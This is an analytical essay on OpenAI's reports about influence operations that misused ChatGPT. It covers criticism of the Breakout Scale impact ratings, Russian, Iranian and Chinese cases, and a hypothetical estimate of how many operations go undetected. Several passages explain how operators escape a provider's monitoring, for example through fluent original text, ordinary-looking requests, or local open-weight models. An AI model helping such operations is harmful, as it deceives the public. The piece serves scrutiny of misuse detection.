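Nimmo had addressed the operation's impact on the day the report came out. He told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that the Chinese operation was trying to interfere in it, but he saw no sign that it had succeeded. In CyberScoop's fuller version of his remarks, he called the views of many participants on both sides "reasonable" and "sincerely held". He objected to a covert foreign operation posing as Americans, especially one that used "the very AI that it attacks".

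This is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI blamed China for the opposition to data centres, but it does not address the conflict of interest. Nimmo does not appear to have discussed that conflict in public, either on the call or after Gizmodo's article.

The subject came up again at the end of August, when Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported that about 200 suspected Chinese accounts had been posting against data centres. X's safety team had found them in a bot farm of some 200,000 accounts, of which they made up about 0.1 per cent. The headline was far stronger than this finding, and Axios itself called the organic opposition "very real" later in the article. X has an interest here too, because its owner, Elon Musk, depends on data centres for his AI businesses.

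The announcement partly supported OpenAI's account. TechSpot noticed that at least two of X's example images had already appeared in the June report, and DiResta thought X had found part of the same network. X also used almost the same words as OpenAI to describe the accounts, saying they posted in a way that could "manipulate a legitimate debate" about American AI.

DiResta thought OpenAI had been much more forthcoming than X, which did not disclose how much engagement the 200 accounts had received or what the other 199,800 were doing. Politicians were already describing the 200 accounts as 200,000. Linvill reconstructed some of the activity himself and found that the network had essentially no audience, as Nimmo had told reporters in June. DiResta still considered the removal worthwhile, but wanted independent researchers to see the data, as they had when X was Twitter.

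## The charge that the reports understate misuse

Linvill's finding about the data centre accounts agreed with OpenAI's, but two years earlier, in October 2024, he had told the Washington Post that Nimmo "works for a corporation" and "has certain incentives to downplay the impact". The Post's profile of Nimmo, reprinted in the Sun Journal, reported that some of his other peers worried that OpenAI was minimising how much its products could help propagandists. Investors had recently valued the company at $157 billion. The American presidential election was weeks away, and some policymakers feared that ChatGPT would let foreign governments confuse voters more effectively than Russia had in 2016.

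Bender made nearly the opposite complaint, that OpenAI gained by making Chinese propaganda look threatening. Both criticisms could be right, since a company can benefit when its enemies look frightening and its product looks harmless.

Linvill objects that OpenAI may have underrated operations it caught. Other researchers worry more about operations it has never caught, which no rating method would reveal.

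### The scale as a defence

In the same profile, Nimmo said he measures impact with a scale he developed before the 2020 election, years before he joined OpenAI. *The Breakout Scale* set out the categories two years before ChatGPT existed, which is a good answer to any suspicion that OpenAI invented its criteria to suit itself. Even then, Nimmo was not entirely independent of the technology industry. Facebook had given him access to data for his wider research, and Google, Facebook and Twitter were all donors to Brookings, which says donations do not influence its findings.

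But OpenAI applies the scale to its own cases, and its investigators decide which posts to look for and when to stop looking. Outsiders' work has cast doubt on at least two of the ratings. OpenAI originally rated "Stop News" too high, and it probably rated the Burke Institute too low, since the Czech investigation later found the institute's index in reputable media. These cases show that a rating depends on how much of the spread the investigators have found when they publish, though two cases are too few to show a bias.

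The scale also measures only spread, and Nimmo claimed only that it compares "probable impact". Reading "Category 2" as "harmless" therefore goes beyond his claim.

The difficulty is greatest with operators who do not want a large audience. The Chinese operators who reportedly posed as US immigration officials needed to frighten only one dissident, and they could have succeeded without anyone else seeing the message. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that Nimmo's scale suits operations that seek virality but falls short for others. It quotes Anthropic, which in April 2025 described a for-hire operation whose fake personas promoted clients' political narratives. Anthropic wanted new frameworks "centered around relationship building and community integration" to use alongside Nimmo's.

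*Impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) lists Nimmo's Breakout Scale beside two alternatives, the Impact-Risk Index and the Response-Impact Framework. OpenAI itself went beyond the scale in August 2026, when it wrote that the Burke Institute's significance lay "less in the audience it reached" than in the infrastructure its operators had built. That judgement was sensible, but the scale has no category for that kind of significance.

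### The October 2026 report

In its October 2026 report, OpenAI gave one operation Category 5, its highest rating so far, and part of another Category 4. It would hardly have published these ratings if it always played down impact.

The Category 5 case was "Dark Clark", in which people in Russia targeted several Latin American countries and used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors. According to those reports, they posed as Lima's education authority in May 2026 and emailed schools to tell them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR found that a Peruvian outlet had reported one such event at a school. After a Polish news site covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from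 entering the country.

Without that one response, the same stories in the same outlets would have fallen into Category 4. So the scale can also overstate an operation's importance, because a politician's remark counts even if few people hear it. OpenAI was at least careful with the operators' own claims, warning that they had also taken credit for events they had nothing to do with.

The Iranian case, "Bogus Bylines", is more useful for comparing methods. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators placed nearly 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated social media comments in English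 and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2.

The same people did both, so the difference probably had a lot to do with the route they chose. OpenAI similarly concluded from all 30 influence operations it had exposed that those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Part of this is true by definition, because mainstream coverage counts as Category 4 on the scale however many people read it. The audience figures for the Iranian case offer some separate support, although they count followers rather than readers.

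The Iranian articles also complicate Nimmo's argument in May 2024 that AI could produce content but could not help much with distribution, the old problem of getting content in front of people in a credible way. The Iranians relied on editors for distribution, and ChatGPT helped them write articles that editors would accept. Linvill told NPR that AI was "valuable to them above and beyond just being a shortcut", and that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. OpenAI said both October operations were close to those of the pre-AI age, with AI making "some of the workflows easier".

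The Breakout Scale cannot settle this disagreement because it rates the whole operation, not the model's contribution to it. A Category 4 rating shows that outlets published the articles, but not whether those outlets would have rejected them without ChatGPT's editing. OpenAI presumably has both the drafts that the Iranians pasted in and the edited versions, so it is better placed than anyone to show how much the model improved the articles.

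### Operations that others found

Josh Goldstein thought well of OpenAI's first report on influence operations, but he told GZERO Media in 2024 that people should not "over-index" on it, because nobody knew "what operations have yet to be discovered". In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), he and other researchers, some from OpenAI, had warned that language models might make operations harder to discover because they write new text each time. Russian trolls in 2016 often copied real Americans' posts to hide their imperfect English, and researchers could catch them by finding the originals. Trolls with a model that writes fluent, original English don't need to copy posts, so researchers lose that clue.

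When the first report came out, Nimmo also warned in an NPR story that this was "not the time for complacency". He said operations that had failed for years "can suddenly break out if nobody's looking for them".

The Sun Journal profile noted that OpenAI had only a handful of full-time investigators looking for misuse, far fewer than Meta. Nimmo answered in 2024 that investigators could also use AI to analyse far more material than they could read themselves. He liked to say "We can use magic, too," which he called a misquote from Harry Potter.

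Automated searches help less when an operator's requests look like everyone else's. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) began with two invoices for ordinary monthly subscriptions costing a little over €20 each. The email addresses on them led to Artur Tevosyan, who coordinates influence operations in the Central African Republic for Politology. The Politology network was once the propaganda arm of the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner Group and now works for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

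When the investigators told OpenAI, it linked the subscriptions to a group of ChatGPT accounts, some already inactive, and suspended them. An OpenAI representative said the users had mostly translated and summarised press reviews about the country and done open-source research. All Eyes on Wagner acknowledged that such requests would not normally trigger any safeguard. But a Russian intelligence operation was using ChatGPT, and OpenAI apparently acted only after outsiders sent it the evidence.

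Journalists knew a good deal about Politology by then. Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda Machine* drew on 76 leaked internal documents (1,431 pages) sent anonymously to the editor of the African newspaper *The Continent*. In February, *Russian agents* (Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado, 2026) reported that the network had opened an office in Bolivia in 2024. OpenAI's "Dark Clark" report, which also covered Bolivia, came out almost eight months later.

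"Dark Clark" and Politology may be the same organisation, but OpenAI could not establish whether they are. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, notes that the "Dark Clark" operators claimed credit for work that others had attributed to Politology, including a false story about Argentina's president buying Cartier collars for his dogs. The operators also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology.

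Outsiders have sometimes found more activity of the same kind than OpenAI described. OpenAI's February 2026 report covered one dubious expert in African media, "Dr Manuel Godsin". That August, Graphika's *Umbrae Ex Machina*, produced with Code for Africa, exposed 44 ghost reporters and fake experts with Russian links who had been spreading pro-Kremlin narratives in African outlets since 2021. OpenAI could not have seen the earliest of this work because it predates ChatGPT.

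OpenAI may not be able to see the activity of GoLaxy, a Chinese company, at all. *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025) discusses 399 pages of leaked documents about the company's "Smart Propaganda System". GoLaxy collected millions of data points a day from social media and used them to tailor messages. It designed fake personas to escape detection, and its targets included the Hong Kong protests of 2020 and Taiwan's 2024 election. Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University, who received the documents, found pictures of members of the US Congress in them but could not tell what GoLaxy was collecting about the United States.

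Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson inferred from a DeepSeek partnership mentioned on GoLaxy's website that the company was moving towards generative AI. If GoLaxy runs DeepSeek's open-weight models on its own machines, OpenAI can't see its prompts. The Chinese user in the "cyber special operations" case described colleagues experimenting with a similar setup. But the leak is mainly evidence of what GoLaxy built and whom it wanted to influence, not of a large and successful campaign that OpenAI missed.

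An influence operation can continue without OpenAI's models after OpenAI bans its accounts. In May 2024, OpenAI banned accounts linked to Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitates news websites. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), by the commercial investigations firm Alethea, found Doppelganger active again in October 2026, targeting the American midterms and elections in Israel and France. More than 1,000 inauthentic accounts on X had produced an estimated 150,000 quote-posts in three days, which drew little authentic engagement. The operators may not have used an OpenAI model this time, in which case there was no activity on OpenAI's platform for its investigators to detect.

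### A hypothetical estimate

These cases show that OpenAI's list is incomplete, but they don't show how much it leaves out. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake, and they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake.

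Suppose, purely hypothetically, that OpenAI finds 40 influence operations, outside researchers find 20, and 5 are on both lists. The formula multiplies the two totals and divides by the overlap:

(40 × 20) ÷ 5 = 160 operations in all

The 20 operations that outsiders found are the second batch. OpenAI had also found 5 of them, or a quarter, so its own 40 should be about a quarter of the total, which would be about 160. The two lists together contain 55 different operations, which would leave about 105 that nobody had found.

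The formula assumes that being on one list does not make an operation more likely to be on the other. That is probably false here, because both sides tend to catch careless operators, such as those who post ChatGPT's refusals or reuse an email address. This makes the overlap larger and the estimate smaller. If another 300 operations were so careful that neither side ever caught one, the counts of 40, 20 and 5 would not change, and the formula would still give 160 when the true total was at least 300.

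Tips also lower the estimate, because the overlap grows each time one side tells the other what it has found. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp, and OpenAI added Tevosyan's accounts to its list because of the invoices from All Eyes on Wagner.

The estimate of 160 would also include operations that never used ChatGPT. If 10 of the outsiders' 20 had used only other models, a fairer test of OpenAI would compare its 40 with the remaining 10. With the same 5 matches, the estimate would fall to 80 operations that used ChatGPT, and OpenAI would have caught half of them.

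With real cases, even counting the matches would be difficult. If an investigator decided that "Dark Clark" and Politology were the same operation, the number of matches might rise from 5 to 6, which would lower the estimate from 160 to about 133.
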